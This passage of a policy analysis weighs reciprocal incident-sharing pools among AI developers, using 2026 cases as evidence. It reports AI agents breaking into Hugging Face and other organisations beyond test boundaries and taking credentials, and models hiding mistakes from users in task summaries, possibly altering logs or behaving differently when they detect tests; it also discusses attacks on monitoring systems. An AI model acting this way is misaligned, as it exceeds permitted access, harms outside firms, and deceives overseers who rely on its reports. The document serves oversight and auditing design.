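| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 16 July (the attack), later in July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
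| Anthropic models breach three organisations in misconfigured tests | From April 2026 | Unclear | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Meta reports a similar incident | Unclear | Unclear | Months after the event | Meta |

The Meta entry is based on *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express, which also names the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among companies that reported late. Google also had a case, which reportedly involved the same outside evaluation supplier as Meta's. A supplier with several clients could notice a repeated fault in its test set-up before any of them did.

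OpenAI knew about the wiki but chose not to disclose it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). The company later said that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It acknowledged another intrusion, into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders made it public. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testing partners had also identified incidents in which its models went beyond the boundaries of a test.

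In mid-September OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing such behaviour and published six cases. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered them. OpenAI had known about the access key for 114 days, and about models that wrote instructions into their own task summaries to hide mistakes from users for 69 days.

Incident-reporting laws did little to make these events public. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* says the public learned of them from researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators. California officials said the Hugging Face attack fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports, although OpenAI notified the European Union. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI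 pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

#### What a give-to-get rule might have changed

Nobody ran a pool with such a rule, so we can only infer how it would have affected these cases. It probably would not have revealed the Hugging Face attack any sooner. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, so the rule could not have made OpenAI report it earlier.

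The access key is a better candidate for the rule. If members had been required to report within 30 days, OpenAI's rivals would have heard about it by 24 June, 17 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. They could have checked whether their own agents took credentials they came across. It is doubtful that this would have helped much, since OpenAI had the information itself and the attack still happened.

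Whether OpenAI had to share the wiki case would have depended on how the pool defined what members must report. OpenAI could honestly have left the case out of a pool of "security incidents", but not out of one that also covered unauthorised activity on outside websites.

*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence: after July, developers quickly identified incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Learning about one company's failure apparently led others to look for their own. A confidential report in May might have started that search two months earlier. But the disclosure that started it was public, and anyone could read it without contributing anything.

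FMF members may also have told one another about some of these incidents in private. The agreement covers model autonomy, so the incidents fell within its scope.

### Testing the five conditions

The pools described so far work best when members often have something to report, use a common format, and can be checked. Members must also gain from access, and excluding a member should do little harm to anyone else. The table applies these conditions to three kinds of finding.

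| Condition | Routine test results | Incidents | New dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent events | Yes | Yes, if minor ones count | No |
| Common format | Partly | Not yet | No |
| Checkable submissions | Mostly, by repeating the test | Partly, from logs | Only with access to the model |
| Private gain from access | Moderate | High | High, but risky for the public |
| Little harm from exclusion | Yes | No | No |

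#### Frequency

Developers test models throughout training, so a member that sent no test results for a month would stand out. How quickly an operator could catch a member hiding incidents depends on what counts as an incident. The test in the previous section needs about 18 expected events to catch a member that hides half of them. OpenAI's six published cases span about ten months, and at that rate the test would take around two and a half years. If California's 80 incidents had all happened in one year, it would take less than three months.

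Neither figure is a true rate. OpenAI described its six cases as an initial set, and a state suing the company has reason to count broadly. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. New dangerous capabilities are much rarer than incidents, since they tend to appear with a new generation of models.

#### Format

Test results depend on the set-up. OpenAI notes that some cyber tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying capabilities. Suppose one developer reports that its model completed 60 per cent of a set of attacks with safeguards off, and another reports 20 per cent with safeguards on. The second model may be safer, less capable or neither. A common format would have to record the tools, safeguards and number of attempts. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers guidance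 on designing such tests.

AI companies have no agreed format for reporting incidents. When OpenAI released its framework in September, it acknowledged that the industry had no explicit standard for disclosing misbehaviour by models, and hoped that its own would be a first step. Reports of newly found capabilities are even harder to standardise, because a form written in advance can list only the dangers its writers thought of.

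#### Checking

An outsider with access to a model can repeat a test, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with each other's models in 2025. Repeating a test exposes a false result, but it doesn't show whether the developer left other results out. A developer can run 20 tests and report only the best 15.

Incidents involving outsiders leave evidence with the victim. For other incidents, an auditor depends on the developer's logs, which the AI system under investigation may have altered. Bank and chemical records don't have this weakness. The models that hid mistakes in their task summaries did something similar. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, warned in October that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour and that the tools for observing them need strong protection. According to METR's *Updates*, staff from METR and another research group spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system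 for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities. One METR employee had found similar weaknesses at Anthropic in March. An honest manager could therefore sign a false nil return because the monitoring system missed an incident.

#### Private gain

Hearing about a rival's incident lets a developer fix the same fault before its own agents cause harm. Routine test results are less useful because they mainly show whether its safeguards are better or worse than average.

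Details of a new capability may be the most valuable information a member could share, but some of what makes them valuable also makes sharing them unwise. In November METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR as noting that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. A rule that required members to share such details would spread the capability as well as the warning.

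#### Exclusion

A developer that misses a warning about escaping agents may endanger companies that never joined the pool, such as Hugging Face, whereas being unable to see rivals' test scores does not make a developer much more dangerous.

Many people who need warnings could not qualify for them by contributing findings. Matias and Zhang describe a demonstration at the University of Toronto in which freely available models, running on local machines, powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. They also count hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools in circulation by early 2026. A small firm that runs one of these tools has no laboratory and few findings that OpenAI or Google would want.

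### The case for reciprocity and the case against

Reciprocity needs no new law, which is an advantage while American legislation is stalled. Meserole argued before Congress that strengthening existing channels would be faster and more effective than building new institutions. According to the comment on the FMF, a company's lawyers and press officers may approve sharing a sensitive finding privately with other laboratories when they would refuse to publish it.

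Both are arguments for voluntary sharing, not for excluding members that share nothing. A give-to-get rule would add that penalty. It might also make existing members more willing to admit newcomers, which matters because the FMF intends to try sharing with developers outside its membership.

How much the penalty would add depends on what a developer already stands to lose by hiding an incident. Suppose an incident would cost the developer 25 in lawsuits and lost business if it became public, and a hidden incident has a 40 per cent chance of coming out. Hiding it then has an expected cost of 10. If the developer would also lose access worth 10 when the incident came out, the expected cost would rise by 4, to 14.

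| Cost of reporting in confidence | Without exclusion | With exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Reports | Reports |
| 12 | Hides | Reports |
| 20 | Hides | Hides |

The rule affects whether a firm reports only when reporting costs it between 10 and 14. Keeping reports confidential does more good than exclusion if it reduces that cost from 20 to 8. Legal protection would also help by lowering the cost. A new federal council for sharing information about threats to essential services omits the liability protection that its predecessor gave participants, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. The FMF warns that firms will share less if taking part in an exchange exposes them to reporting duties.

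Confidentiality is difficult with so few members. An FMF member reading an anonymous report knows that it came from one of five others, and a description of the model could narrow these to one. Expelling a member would also deprive the pool of a large share of the information it could collect. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta has signed the FMF agreement, but a stricter rule might drive it away.

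GovAI criticizes the present system and wants incidents investigated independently and the lessons spread across the industry. A reciprocity rule can require a developer to share its own account of what went wrong, but it cannot ensure that the account is thorough or impartial. Matias and Zhang see an urgent need for independent reporting that covers open models and agents. An exchange among six large companies would not reach most users of those systems.

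### A split design

An operator could apply different terms to different findings, as the table shows.

| Information | Who receives it | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent warnings, with the hazard and the immediate remedy | Every developer and any other firm at risk | Nothing |
| Test results, incident reports and details of their causes | Contributing developers | Run agreed tests and open their logs to an auditor |
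| Technical details of new dangerous capabilities | The auditor, and the few bodies able to prepare defences | Satisfy security checks, case by case |

The Hugging Face attack shows how the first two layers might work. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, the operator could have warned everyone that an intruder had broken into a company that hosts AI models, and passed on any signs of the intrusion that Hugging Face had found, without knowing who was responsible. Once OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, the operator could then have issued another warning for every developer to check the barriers around its own cyber tests. Contributors would also have received a fuller account, including the test configuration and the route the agents took.

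A warning to "everyone" cannot always be public, because details of an unfixed flaw help attackers as much as defenders. In those cases, the operator would have to warn affected firms privately first. The federal coordination group already connects AI developers with banks, hospitals and energy companies, so it could pass on these warnings if the government widened its mandate.

#### Judging contribution by tests and logs

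Under the split design, a developer earns access by looking for problems, whether or not it finds any. It might run a fixed set of tests on its strongest internal model each month and submit every result. Airlines similarly contribute data from ordinary flights to IATA's flight data exchange. A new developer could join with its first model, and a developer with no incidents to report would have no reason to invent them.

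Test results alone would not be enough, because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showing that this awareness changes how models behave. A perfect score may therefore show only that the model recognised the test. Logs from everyday work inside the company are harder to dismiss for this reason.

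An auditor that read only a sample of the logs could easily miss a break-in. If one agent run in 20,000 involves a break-in, a random sample of 1,000 runs has about a 5 per cent chance of including one. The auditor would need about 60,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance. It would do better to search all the logs with its own software and compare them with network records that the agents cannot edit. An agent that reached an outside website should appear in both.

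This requires much more of members than the FMF does. Logs may contain customers' data and reveal how a company trains its models, so developers are unlikely to give rivals access to them. They might give access to a third party that passes on only the findings.

Developers have already done something similar. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the rival developers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence about how well they controlled their agents. METR wrote each company a private report in return, and the companies approved which confidential evidence could appear in the public version but had no editorial control, according to METR's own summary in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. An operator could build on it by giving the comparative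 results only to companies that took part.

### Whether embedded evaluators could be the auditor

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Later that month six companies, including Google and Meta, signed a White House accord promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

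#### Anthropic

Anthropic started first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would show the evidence to evaluators, who could publish reasoned conclusions.

The team's six members have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team may publish assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR may say what kind of material Anthropic removed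 and whether it agrees with the removal, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

These terms would suit an auditor well. METR can talk freely to staff and can start from the company's own records, which is how an auditor finds omissions. The exception for privileged material could matter, though, because companies often investigate serious incidents through their lawyers.

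The team may also be too small. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get teams of examiners and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Checking a nil return is a narrower job than auditing the whole company, so six people might manage it if they could search the logs automatically.

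#### OpenAI

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, divides the work among four organisations.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
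| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a form of training by reward | One training run |
| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |

Critics said this fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal Slack, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

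An auditor for a pool would find the rules on evidence especially awkward. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) reports these terms and argues that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, with Hugging Face as its example, but its first project covers a single training run. Even if METR found a great deal of misbehaviour in that run, it would have no basis for certifying that OpenAI had reported every incident elsewhere in the company.

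#### From separate reviews to a shared audit

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it is the obvious candidate to compare them. Its access at Anthropic is already close to what an auditor would need, but at OpenAI it would need the incident records and a longer engagement. Google and Meta would have to admit an auditor on similar terms. Otherwise, members under lighter inspection could report less and still get the same access to the shared findings.

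The companies would also have to let the auditor tell a pool whether each member's report was complete. METR's right to publish at Anthropic already goes further. At other companies, a short certificate might be easier to negotiate than a public report, since the auditor could certify that it had searched the agreed records and found no unreported incident, without describing their contents.

Holding several rivals' secrets would make the auditor a target. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's systems in the other. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. A permanent auditor would probably have to leave most of the logs on each developer's premises and take away only its conclusions.
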